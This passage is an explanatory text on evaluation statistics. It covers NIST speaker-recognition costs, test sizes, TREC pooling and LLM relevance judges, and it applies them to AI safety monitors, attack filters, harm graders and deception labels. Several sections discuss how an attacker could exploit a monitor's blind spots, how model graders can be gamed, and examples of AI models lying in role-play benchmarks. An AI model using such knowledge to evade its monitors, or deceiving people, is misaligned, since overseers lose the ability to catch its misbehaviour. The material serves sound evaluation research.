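The new weights also changed which methods looked promising. Scheffer, Ferrer and colleagues scored the parts of one leading entry under both settings in *The SRI NIST 2010 Speaker Recognition Evaluation System*. On ordinary telephone calls, the detection cost of a subsystem based on pitch, loudness and timing rose from 0.62 under the old weights to 0.99 under the new ones, so it was almost worthless by itself. Two stronger subsystems swapped rank. The one that modelled the sound of the voice directly went from 0.16 to 0.57, while the one that used the adjustments a speech recogniser makes for each speaker went from 0.18 to 0.47.

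A subsystem that scored poorly alone could still improve a combination. One that relied on a speaker's habitual word sequences had a cost of 1.00 by itself under the new weights, no better than rejecting everyone, yet it helped the best combinations on the same calls. An organiser who used the cost to choose which lines of research to continue could easily have dropped this one.

NIST's own assessment, *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2011), found that many systems had lower false alarm rates and suggested that the new measure may have helped to focus research on reducing them. But a team can cut false alarms just by raising its threshold, so lower rates alone are weak evidence of better methods.

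*Towards Reduced False-Alarms Using Cohorts* (Karam, Campbell and Dehak, 2011) is more direct evidence that research followed the metric, because its method was aimed specifically at lowering the new cost. Existing methods were built to separate targets from non-targets in general, but at a beta of 999 the few strangers who sound most like the target are nearly all that matters. The researchers therefore compared both recordings in each trial with thousands of recordings of other people. If the two recordings resembled those of other people more than they resembled each other, the system lowered the score.

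On trials from the 2008 evaluation, which the group used for development, one version of this method cut the minimum cost by 25%, from 0.447 to 0.333, but raised the equal error rate, the older and more popular measure, from 1.32% to 2.07%. Another version reached almost the same cost, 0.335, without raising the equal error rate, so the trade-off was avoidable.

Most of the gain disappeared on the 2010 test. The first version cut the minimum cost there by only 5%, from 0.421 to 0.400, and the second made it slightly worse. Karam and colleagues attributed part of the problem to their collection of strangers, which resembled the 2008 recordings more closely than the 2010 ones. After they added recordings from 2008 to the collection, the first version's advantage over a similarly updated baseline grew to 10%. The new weights had led researchers to work on keeping false alarms rare, as NIST intended,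 but their gains depended heavily on the choice of data.

By 2024 NIST had moved to betas of 99 and 199, well above the old setting and well below that of 2010.

### Averaging so that easy trials don't dominate

A test usually contains more of some kinds of trial than others, often because they were easier to collect. If the organiser pools all trials, the most common kind largely determines the score. For 2024, NIST divided the audio trials into eight partitions by the speaker's sex, whether both recordings came from the same type of source (telephone or video), and whether both were in the same language. It computed the cost for each partition at both betas, then averaged the results with equal weight for each partition.

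Suppose one of eight partitions is easy and holds 90% of the target trials and 90% of the non-target trials. A system's cost is 0.10 on that partition and 0.50 on each of the other seven. Pooling all the trials would give a cost of 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.14, while averaging over the partitions would give (0.10 + 7 × 0.50) / 8 = 0.45. Improving only on the easy trials could lower that average by at most 0.0125.

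The system has to use the same thresholds in every partition. Scores often run higher for some kinds of recording than for others, and a separate threshold for each kind would hide the problem. For the minimum cost, too, NIST weights the partitions equally and looks for a single threshold for all of them. The rule gives teams a reason to make scores comparable across conditions. *Analysis of the ABC Classification Backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) found that calibration which takes the recording conditions into account could reduce the harm from mismatched sources, but the usual score normalisation methods did not help.

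Equal weights are also a choice, and they may not match any real use. An average also hides a single bad partition. If a system's cost is 0.20 in seven partitions and 1.00 in the eighth, the average is 0.30, which looks acceptable even though the system is worthless for one kind of recording. Organisers can deal with this by publishing the results for each partition. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of source, language and amount of speech, among other factors, on the audio results.

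### Monitors for rare misbehaviour

The same calculation applies to AI safety monitors. Suppose an AI company's monitor reads a million logs of agents' work each day, and 100 of them contain serious misbehaviour. P is then 0.0001. If the company considers a missed case 100 times as bad as a false alarm, beta is (1/100) × 0.9999 / 0.0001, or about 100, which is almost the same as NIST's first setting for 2024.

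A monitor that misses 10% of misbehaviour and flags 1% of clean logs would catch 90 cases a day and raise 9,999 false alarms, so reviewers would find one real case in every 112 alerts. Its normalised cost is 0.10 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.10, which is worse than having no monitor. On a test with equal numbers of clean and misbehaving logs, 99% of its alerts would be correct, but in use fewer than 1% would be. The miss and false alarm rates are the same in both cases, so an organiser should report them and apply the expected frequency of misbehaviour afterwards, as NIST does.

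Machine learning researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen target trial scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target trial. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. In an invented example, monitor A gives its highest scores to 2% of the clean logs and ranks every misbehaving log above the other 98%. Monitor B ranks 70% of the misbehaving logs above every clean log, but it can't tell the other 30% from clean logs at all.

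| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Equal error rate | 2% | 23% |
| Lowest possible cost at a beta of 100 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| False alarms per day before the first real case | about 20,000 | none |

Monitor A does much better than Monitor B on both popular measures, but it is useless to this company. Reviewers would have to read some 20,000 clean logs before they reached the first real case. Monitor B would give them 70 real cases with no false alarms. AUC is misleading here because it gives equal weight to all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%, and the company can't tolerate any above about 1%.

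Monitor B's advantage depends on the mix of misbehaviour staying the same. If someone learns which 30% of misbehaviour it can't detect and uses only those methods, its miss rate at the same threshold rises to 100%. The cost formula doesn't capture this risk, because it weights all misses equally and averages over whatever cases the organiser has collected.

Tests of defences against malicious users often report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get through. When the defence is a filter that blocks messages, this is the miss rate on attacks, and a filter that blocks everything scores a perfect 0%. Suppose one in 1,000 messages is an attack, and letting it through is 50 times as costly as blocking an innocent message. Beta is then about 20. A filter that lets through 5% of attacks and blocks 3% of innocent messages has a cost of 0.05 + 20 × 0.03 = 0.65. A filter that lets through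 10% of attacks and blocks 0.1% of innocent messages has twice the attack success rate, but its cost is only 0.10 + 20 × 0.001 = 0.12.

The attack success rate also depends on the mix of attacks the organiser chooses. If 900 of 1,000 test attacks are old tricks that always fail, and the other 100 use a new method that works 80% of the time, the attack success rate is 8%. A real attacker would use the new method. Averaging the rates for each type of attack, as NIST averages over partitions, would raise the figure to 40%, but only the rate for the most effective type shows what a well-informed attacker could do. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

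NIST's formula needs a value for P, and nobody knows how often AI agents will seriously misbehave. The cost of a miss is just as uncertain. If the company in the example considered a miss 10,000 times as costly as a false alarm, beta would be about 1, and the monitor with 10% misses and 1% false alarms would have a cost of 0.11 instead of being worse than no monitor. An organiser can score monitors at several betas, announced in advance, and check whether their ranking changes. If the number of human reviewers is the main limit, it is simpler to fix the false alarm rate. If the company's staff can check 1,000 false alarms a day, the false alarm rate must stay at about 0.1%, and the organiser can compare the monitors' miss rates at that level.

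In either case, the developers should have to set the threshold before the test, because a company running a monitor on live agents has no answer key to help it choose the best threshold.

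## How much data to provide for training and testing

A test can contain a million trials and still measure a system's miss rate poorly if only ten of them are misses. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of errors an evaluator observes, so tests have to grow as systems improve.

### The rule of 30

Biometric testers commonly plan tests with a rule that George Doddington proposed. According to *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002), once a test has produced 30 errors, an evaluator can say with 90% confidence that the system's real error rate lies no more than 30% above or below the measured one. For example, if a system makes 30 errors in 3,000 trials, its observed rate is 1% and its true rate probably lies between 0.7% and 1.3%.

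The rule follows from the binomial distribution. When trials are independent and errors are rare, the standard deviation of the number of errors is roughly the square root of the expected number. For 30 expected errors, that is about 5.5, or 18%. In a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, and 1.645 × 18% is about 30%.

To plan a test, the organiser divides 30 by the error rate that a good system should reach. For a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this gives

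target trials = 30 / 0.05 = 600

non-target trials = 30 / 0.001 = 30,000

Greater precision requires a much larger test, because halving the margin takes about four times as many errors. The error counts below come from *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology* (Iyer, 2015), a talk by a NIST statistician.

| Margin at 90% confidence | Errors needed | Target trials at 5% misses | Non-target trials at 0.1% false alarms |
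|---|---|---|---|
| ±30% | 30 | 600 | 30,000 |
| ±20% | 73 | 1,460 | 73,000 |
| ±10% | 276 | 5,520 | 276,000 |
| ±5% | 1,090 | 21,800 | 1,090,000 |

Iyer warns against reading the rule as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors occur, because the organiser would then not know the size of the test in advance. The number of trials needed also depends on the metric. When NIST raised the weight on false alarms in 2010, the lowest detection costs shifted to false alarm rates as low as 0.01%, where the rule requires 300,000 non-target trials.

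A related "rule of 3" applies when a system makes no errors. After N independent trials without an error, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 3/N, so after 300 such trials the rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### Many trials from few speakers

Both rules assume independent trials, but the trials in speaker tests are far from independent. *The 2016 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Kheyrkhah and colleagues) reports 19,298 target trials and 946,098 non-target trials in the Cantonese part of the test, all drawn from 701 calls by 100 speakers. A hundred people form only 4,950 pairs, so each pair accounts for at least 191 non-target trials on average. The true average is higher because NIST never paired a man with a woman.

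Errors tend to cluster by speaker. If a woman's voice changes a lot from day to day, a system may miss her in most of her target trials, and another 50 trials with her voice would mostly repeat what the first few had shown. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × rho

Here m is the number of trials per speaker, and rho is the correlation between the errors on two trials of the same speaker. Rho is 0 if the speaker makes no difference to the errors and 1 if a system gets either all or none of a speaker's trials right. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

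The Cantonese test had about 193 target trials per speaker. If rho were 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 192 × 0.05, or 10.6, and the 19,298 target trials would be equivalent to about 1,820 independent ones. If rho were 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 490. At a miss rate of 5%, the evaluator would then see about 965 misses, but they would carry only as much information as 24 independent misses, too few for the rule of 30. More calls from the same people would hardly help, because as the number of trials per speaker grows, the effective number of trials approaches the number of speakers divided by rho, which is 500 when rho is 0.2. Non-target trials are harder to analyse because each involves two speakers, and the simple formula covers only one kind of cluster.

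Wu, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement Uncertainties of Three Score Distributions and Two Thresholds with Data Dependency*, measured the effect for 40 systems from NIST's 2012 speaker test. They used the bootstrap, which draws scores at random from the real test, with repeats allowed, to make thousands of simulated tests. The spread of a system's detection cost across these tests estimates its uncertainty. They first drew individual scores, treating them all as independent. In a second version, they drew speakers and then drew scores from each chosen speaker.

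For the best system, the standard error rose from 0.000018 to 0.000172. Part of the increase came from discarding about half the data, because the second method needed equal numbers of scores per speaker. After allowing for this, Wu and colleagues put the increase at 6.66 times, which corresponds to a design effect of about 44. That is probably too high for the full test, because discarding scores also reduced the number of speakers with target trials from 394 to 95, and in clustered data losing speakers matters more than losing scores. The gap between the two methods' estimates is still large, and the group found that having tens of thousands of scores did little to reduce it.

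The larger errors make the ranking much less certain. If all scores were independent, the 95% interval for the best system would overlap with only one other system's. When the group allowed for repeated speakers, it overlapped with seven others, so nobody could safely name a winner from the published costs alone. Overlapping intervals don't prove that systems are equally good, though, and comparing their errors directly would be more precise because all the systems were tested on the same trials.

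Reusing speakers is still sensible. *Statistical Analysis for Speaker Recognition Evaluation With Data Dependence* (Wu and Kacker, 2024) describes the practice as ubiquitous because resources are limited. Mansfield and Wayman compare two tests that take the same effort, one with 200 volunteers making six attempts each and one with 240 volunteers making one each. By the formula above, the 1,200 attempts give a more precise estimate than the 240 unless rho exceeds 0.8. Mansfield and Wayman therefore advise organisers to recruit as many people as they can and then collect several samples from each, preferably on different days. They add that once a test is large enough, bias in who volunteers or where the test takes place will outweigh any error due to its size.

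### TREC: many documents, few topics

A retrieval test has two sizes, the number of documents and the number of topics. TREC greatly increased the number of documents. Rowe and colleagues put the largest collection in popular use before 1991 at about 12,000 documents, while the first TREC, in 1992, had about 750,000. *Further reflections on TREC* (Sparck Jones, 2000) describes the much larger files and the use of full texts as a major change from earlier tests. By 1997 the results had confirmed on a large scale that simple statistical methods of indexing and searching could compete with more elaborate ones, as many small tests had suggested.

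Adding documents to a retrieval test makes the task more realistic but does little to make the average score more precise. Scores vary so much between topics that precision depends largely on the number of topics, as it depends on the number of speakers in a speaker test. A TREC round with 750,000 documents and 50 topics therefore has an effective sample size closer to 50 than to 750,000.

Several studies cited in *GenTREC* (Türkmen, Kutlu and colleagues, 2025) found that 50 topics are too few for a reliable evaluation. In 2002, Ellen Voorhees and Chris Buckley used past TREC results to estimate how often a comparison between two systems would reverse with a different set of topics of the same size. They could measure this directly for sets of up to 25 topics and had to extrapolate for larger ones. The reversal rates were higher than they had expected.

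How much test data an organiser needs depends on the size of the difference they want to detect. Suppose the difference in average precision between two systems varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 50 topics, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.15 / √50, or about 0.021. A true difference of 0.06, such as that between systems scoring 0.25 and 0.31, would then be statistically significant about 80% of the time. Many improvements that researchers report are smaller than that. To detect a difference of 0.02 equally often, the organiser would need about 440 topics.

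TREC wrote new topics for each round, and Sparck Jones notes that researchers can sometimes legitimately combine data from several rounds. This is an easy way to get more topics, although teams will already have seen the answers to the older ones.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving research on retrieval. But he told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had influenced web search less since the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up with the size of those used by search companies. TREC had anticipated the problem, and by 1997 it had a separate track for much larger collections. A collection large enough to settle old arguments among researchers can therefore be too small to represent the uses that matter most a few years later.

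### Fixed and open training data

The organiser also decides how much data teams may train on. NIST introduced the fixed condition for speaker recognition in 2016, in which teams train on a common dataset.

The main telephone collection in the 2024 fixed condition, described in Sadjadi (2021), *NIST SRE CTS Superset*, contains 605,760 speech segments from 6,867 people, taken from recordings used to build NIST's tests from 1996 to 2012. Most of the speech is in English, but the set covers more than 50 languages, and each person appears in at least three calls. Sadjadi also reports that a baseline system trained on this set had an equal error rate of about 4.7% on the final test set of a 2020 challenge. If a newcomer's system does much worse with the same data, it probably has a fault.

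A fixed condition works only if the rules also stop teams from using outside data indirectly. NIST applied the 2024 limits to supporting components, such as the program that finds speech in a recording, and banned speech models pre-trained on other data. Teams could still add publicly available noise to vary their training recordings.

Under the fixed condition, scores still depend on teams' skill and computing power as well as their methods, and a comparison holds only for that amount and kind of data. Neural networks did poorly with the 2004 speaker data and well with the 2006 data, so a fixed set of the wrong size could have led an organiser to drop the better method. An organiser could reduce this risk by asking teams to train on a tenth of the set as well as on all of it, to see which methods still improve with more data.

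In 2016, NIST received 103 valid submissions for the fixed condition and only 18 for the open condition, which sets no limit on training data. Eight teams entered both, and the extra data brought them limited gains and sometimes made their results worse. The teams attributed this to differences between the additional recordings and the test data, and to a lack of time to use the recordings well. In the 2022 language evaluation, however, nearly all the teams that entered both conditions did better with the extra data. An open result depends on a team's time and resources as well as on the data, so a small gain doesn't show that more data would be useless.

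A small amount of data that closely matches the test can matter more than a larger amount that doesn't. For its 2016 speaker recognition evaluation, NIST gave teams labelled recordings of 20 speakers and 2,472 unlabelled calls from the same collection as the test, most of them in the two test languages. Sadjadi and colleagues found that using this data effectively was essential for the top systems.

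A shared task on AI safety could hardly ban language models pre-trained on outside data, because nearly every method starts from one. The organiser could instead specify the starting model and the examples for further training. An open condition could then allow any model and any data.

### Error bars for AI safety benchmarks

In a safety benchmark, the scenario usually corresponds to the speaker. Benchmark builders often write a limited number of scenarios and create variants by rewording the request or changing details. *AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. Its 440 tasks consist of four versions each of 110 basic ones.

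Suppose an agent completes 10% of the 440 tasks. Treating the tasks as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±2.8 percentage points. If the correlation (rho) between versions of the same task is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5. The tasks then provide as much information as 176 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±4.4 points.

Repeated runs have the same limitation. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an evaluator may run each of 50 scenarios 100 times. With a rho of 0.3, these 5,000 runs give about as much information as 163 independent ones. The repeats show how consistently a model behaves in each scenario, but not how it would behave in others.

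Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 AI benchmarks in *BetterBench* (2024) and found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for groups of related questions, and found that these could be more than three times as large as standard errors that treat every question as independent. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator can reduce the error in the benchmark accuracy by running the model on the same questions more times. Accuracy on the wider population is normally what matters for safety, and estimating it more precisely requires more questions.

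Miller also recommends comparing models question by question, which can make a small test much more informative. Suppose model A fails 30 of 200 independent scenarios and model B fails 20. If an evaluator treats the two results as separate samples, the difference of 10 has a standard error of about 6.6 and could easily be due to chance. But suppose both models fail the same 18 scenarios, A alone fails another 12 and B alone fails another 2. The standard error of the difference is then about 3.7, and the evidence that B is better is fairly strong. If organisers publish each model's result on every scenario, anyone can make this comparison.

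Testing for rare failures takes far more scenarios. In the earlier example of a company whose agents produce a million logs a day, 100 of them contained serious misbehaviour, a rate of 0.01%. If a new agent behaved well in 1,000 independent test scenarios, its failure rate could still, by the rule of 3, be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 cases a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 independent scenarios with no failures. Rewording a few hundred scenarios 100 times each would not be an adequate substitute.

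## Where the correct answers come from

In speaker tests and in contests with planted backdoors, the organiser has the answers before any team runs its system. An answer can be wrong, for instance if a recruited speaker hands the phone to a relative, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Somebody has to judge relevance, harmfulness and deception case by case. People can read only a small part of a large collection, and they often disagree about what they read. Researchers have studied both problems at TREC since the 1990s and found that a ranking of systems can withstand many errors in the judgments, provided the errors don't favour one kind of system.

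### How pooling works

The TREC-8 collection of 1999 has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, so a complete set of answers would take about 26 million judgments. Assessors made 86,830 of them, or about one in 300. NIST chose which documents they judged by pooling, a method that Karen Sparck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975.

For each topic, NIST takes the first 100 or so documents from some of the systems' ranked lists and merges them into a pool, removing duplicates. An assessor reads every document in the pool without knowing which system returned it, and marks it as relevant or not. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant. NIST then scores all the lists, including those that didn't contribute to the pool.

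In the small example below, systems A and B take part in the evaluation, and somebody builds system C a few years later.

| Rank | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | D2 | D6 |
| 2 | D2 | D4 | D2 |
| 3 | D3 | D5 | D7 |

If NIST pools the first three documents from systems A and B, the assessor reads D1 to D5. If D1, D2 and D4 are relevant, A and B each have two relevant documents out of three, a precision of 0.67. All three of system C's documents are also relevant, but nobody has read D6 or D7, so both count as irrelevant and C's precision is 0.33. C is the best system but ranks last because it works differently from the systems that supplied the pool.

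### Testing whether pooling is fair to new systems

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, looked for this problem in three early TREC collections. Many relevant documents were missing from the pools, so published recall figures were too high. But NIST's *Incompleteness*, a summary of the study, reports that the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems, and that the collections were not biased against systems that had not contributed to the pools.

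Zobel's test treats each system in turn as if it were a newcomer. The evaluator deletes the relevant documents that only that system contributed, then scores the system again. In the example, C's precision would have been 1 if it had contributed to the pool. Removing its two unique documents would lower that to 0.33, revealing the problem.

*Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports that the average change was only 2.2% for TREC-3 and 0.5% for TREC-5. A later, stricter version of the test gave 0.8% for TREC-8. It deletes everything that only one team found, since a team's entries tend to return the same documents. Changing assessors can shift scores by as much, so researchers considered these collections safe to reuse. They were more cautious about two collections for searching across languages, where the average changes were 6.3%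 and 8.0%.

The test can fail when all the pooled systems work in much the same way. They then find the same documents, and few are unique to any team, so the changes are small even if every system has missed the same kind of relevant document.

### Pools that are too small for the collection

Buckley and colleagues found such a gap in a 2005 collection of about a million news stories. One entry, from the company Sabir Research, built its queries from the 250 words that occurred most often in documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same topic in an older collection, instead of relying on the words of the topic itself. Its average precision was only slightly above the median. But 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool were relevant and came from none of the other 49 entries. Without those 405 documents, its score would have fallen by almost a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202.

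The explanation is that most search engines rank documents containing the words of the topic's title first. A larger collection has more such documents, and they fill the pool before the systems reach relevant documents that use other words. NIST had pooled only the first 55 documents from each entry. On 48 of the 50 topics, title words were more common in the relevant documents of the new collection than in those of the older one, which was half the size.

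The problem was probably worse in TREC's collections of 25 million web pages, where a typical title word appeared in almost nine out of ten documents judged relevant. Deleting each team's unique documents changed scores by only 3.9% on average for the 2005 web collection, but nearly all the teams had searched for title words. Buckley and colleagues consider these collections suitable for comparing systems that search for title words, but risky for other uses.

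Assessors can't read many more documents, so one method reduces their work by taking the next document to judge from whichever system has recently supplied relevant ones. In a simulation with the same number of judgments as an ordinary pool of the first 50 documents, it recovered 79% of the relevant documents in the full pool while assessors read only 48% of the irrelevant ones. But methods that favour successful systems can introduce their own bias. Voorhees's *What Gets Measured Gets Done* describes a topic with 324 known relevant documents, on which one entry had 98 relevant documents in its first 100. If assessors had judged only a small number of documents, that entry alone would have supplied a third of the relevant ones they found. Voorhees's earlier talk, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, advises organisers to prefer a smaller, fair set of judgments to a larger one that may be biased.

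Even the scores of teams that did take part can become uninformative when the collection is large. TREC's Deep Learning track used the same procedure successfully in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 the collection grew to 3.7 times its previous size, and on 40 of the 57 topics more than half of the documents assessors read were relevant. Almost any system could fill its first ten places with relevant documents, so precision at ten no longer distinguished good systems from better ones.

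### Neural systems on a collection from 1999

Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, warned that collections pooled from older systems might be unfair to neural ones. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested this on TREC-8. They ran three neural systems and two conventional ones on the old topics. They then pooled the first 50 documents from each together with 52 entries from 1999 that NIST had not pooled at the time, and assessors read the 3,842 documents that nobody had judged before.

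Only 158 of these were relevant, and no single system had found more than 23. The team then ranked all 134 systems twice, with the old answers and with the enlarged set, and compared the two rankings by Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For average precision, tau was 0.993, which means about 30 of the 8,911 pairs swapped order. The effect could be larger on a single topic. One neural system rose 53 places on one topic, although its average precision there increased only from 0.002 to 0.019.

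The team had trained the neural systems on other data, and two of the three scored below plain word matching. Better-adapted systems might have found more unread relevant documents. But the scoring would be unfair to such a system only if it found many of these documents and ranked them above most of the known relevant ones, which Voorhees and colleagues think unlikely.

TREC-8 was also unusually thorough. Its pools included results from searches that people had guided by hand, and these searches alone contributed 1,131 of the 4,728 known relevant documents. The new pools recovered fewer than 100 of those 1,131. Yilmaz and colleagues were concerned with collections built from much shallower pools, and their warning may still be right for those.

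### Why rankings survive disagreement between assessors

For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Voorhees obtained three independent sets of judgments for 48 TREC-4 topics. Two assessors agreed on only about 40% of the documents that either of them called relevant, but the rankings of systems hardly changed when a different set of judgments was used. NIST's slide on this work, *Consistency*, gives an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.938, while a later review gives 0.890. By these figures, between 3% and 6% of pairs of systems changed places.

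Suppose a lenient assessor accepts eight of system A's documents and six of system B's, and a strict assessor accepts half as many from each. A still leads, four to three. The order would change only if the strict assessor rejected mostly A's documents. Random disagreements also tend to cancel out over 50 topics. For these reasons, TREC's organisers trust comparisons between systems on the same collection much more than the scores themselves.

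Assessors disagreed even about simple facts when TREC tested systems that answered factual questions. They gave conflicting verdicts on half of the responses, not counting those that all of them marked as wrong. They often disagreed about whether an answer was exact enough. System rankings based on different assessors' verdicts still had a Kendall's tau above 0.9.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on the 2019 Deep Learning collection. Its queries have no accompanying description of what the user wants, and assessors use four grades of relevance. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged documents for all 43 topics, with two researchers per topic. For a query about types of dysarthria (a speech disorder) in cerebral palsy, one researcher imagined someone worried about a sibling, and the other imagined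 a reader who already knew the medical terms. On some topics, agreement across the four grades was little better than chance, yet tau was still about 0.9.

However, systems based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, varied most in rank and often did worse under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on one popular collection have fitted systems to the opinions of its original assessors. They also scored their own assessors as if they were search engines. On a measure that rewards a good order in the first ten results, the assessors' combined judgments reached about 0.81 out of 1, and the leading systems already scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A higher score on this collection might therefore mean only that a system had learned one assessor's preferences.

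### Language models as judges

A language model can judge documents far more cheaply than people can. It could also fix the main weakness of pooling, because it can judge documents that a new system retrieves and no assessor has read, long after the original assessors have left. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source tool for this, modelled on a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing.

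TREC tried the tool in a 2024 track for systems that search for documents and then write an answer from them. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared NIST's usual manual judging with three procedures that relied on the model to different degrees. Across 77 entries from 19 teams, fully automatic judgments ranked the systems much as the assessors did, although the assessors were stricter. The study concludes that automatic judgments can replace manual ones for measuring a system's overall performance. But *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that the match was weaker on individual topics.

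*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports that other studies put tau at 0.8 or more. A tau of 0.8 means that one pair of systems in ten is in the wrong order. How well a model's judgments rank systems also depends on the metric. *NormasTCU* (2026) found a model's judgments too generous on a specialised Portuguese collection. They were still usable for ranking systems with two measures that depend on the order of results, but inadequate with precision and recall at ten.

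Voorhees had a language model rejudge about 80,000 documents from TREC-8. Its judgments overlapped with the original assessors' by 0.36, about as much as one person's overlap with another's, and tau, the correlation between the two rankings of entries, was 0.88. By the usual standards, the model was a passable assessor. Yet one entry based on searches guided by people fell 74 places out of 129. By itself, such a fall reverses only 74 of the 8,256 pairs of entries and lowers tau by less than 0.02. The ten best entries in TREC-8 were all guided by people, so an organiser who checks only the overall correlation could miss errors that affect the most interesting systems.

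The most serious objection to using a language model as the relevance judge is circularity, which *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised early on. A model that can judge documents can also rank them, so a team can use the judge as its search engine. Suppose 80% of the documents the judge approves are really relevant. A system whose top ten results are all approved documents has a measured precision of 1 but a true precision of about 0.8. Another system has nine relevant documents in its top ten, but the judge approves only seven, so its measured precision is 0.7 and its true precision is 0.9. The evaluation ranks the worse system first, and no system can get credit for recognising relevance better than the judge does.

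This was a practical problem as early as 2024. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) points to entries by a Waterloo team that used a model's judgments as the last ranking step to subvert automatic assessment. Teams can also use such a step without intending to subvert the assessment. The title of *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), which describes one team's entry, lists "ensemble judging" as one of the system's steps. Choosing a judge from a different developer might help, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

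Some researchers want the model to judge the documents it is confident about and people to judge the rest. This saves money, but nobody would see the model's confident mistakes. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) proposes instead to train a separate classifier for each topic on existing judgments. An organiser who uses any automatic judge should also have people judge a random sample of each system's results, including those the automatic judge marked irrelevant, and check whether any system's rank changes under the human judgments.

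### Model graders of harmful output

Safety evaluators often use a language model to decide whether another model's response is harmful, which creates the same circularity. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful responses to 1,000 dangerous requests, and the grader recognises 80 of them, for a measured rate of 8%. If the developer then filters the output with the same grader, the measured rate falls to zero, but the other 20 harmful responses remain and the true rate is 2%. A competitor might use a different filter that stops 95 of the 100, including 76 of the 80 that the grader recognises. Its true rate would be lower, at 0.5%, but it would rank below the first developer because its measured rate would be 0.4%.

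Stable rankings are also less useful in AI safety benchmarks than in text retrieval. TREC is mostly used to compare systems, so a judge who is equally lenient with all of them does little harm. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the actual rate of harmful responses, and a lenient grader understates that rate for every model.

An agent's log that nobody has checked is the equivalent of an unread document. If staff read only the logs that existing monitors flag and treat the rest as clean, a new monitor that catches a different kind of misbehaviour will seem to raise false alarms. Reading a random sample of unflagged logs would reduce this bias, although a small sample will contain few examples of rare misbehaviour.

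### Labels for deception

People can read a response and discuss whether it is harmful, but whether it is deceptive depends on what the model believed and was trying to do. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples they would need to test a detector of strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome.

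It is hard to tell whether a model is deceiving strategically or just producing a trained response. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, they know exactly when it will answer wrongly, but the model may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. Similarly, an organiser who plants a backdoor knows that it exists but not whether the model intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet when it wants to play. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Researchers can likewise change what a model is told about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes, but they have to do this carefully for each kind of example.

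Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether an answer is a lie. In the honesty benchmark MASK, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, which would count as a lie under MASK's rules. But the model also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, all but one rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question itself may have biased the models' answers toward suspicion, so the result is only suggestive.

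A prompt may also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and found it very hard to make the model drop the claim. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, saying so was not a lie, even though it contradicted what the model says elsewhere. An organiser who labels every such contradiction as deception would penalise a detector that correctly classifies a sincere statement as honest.

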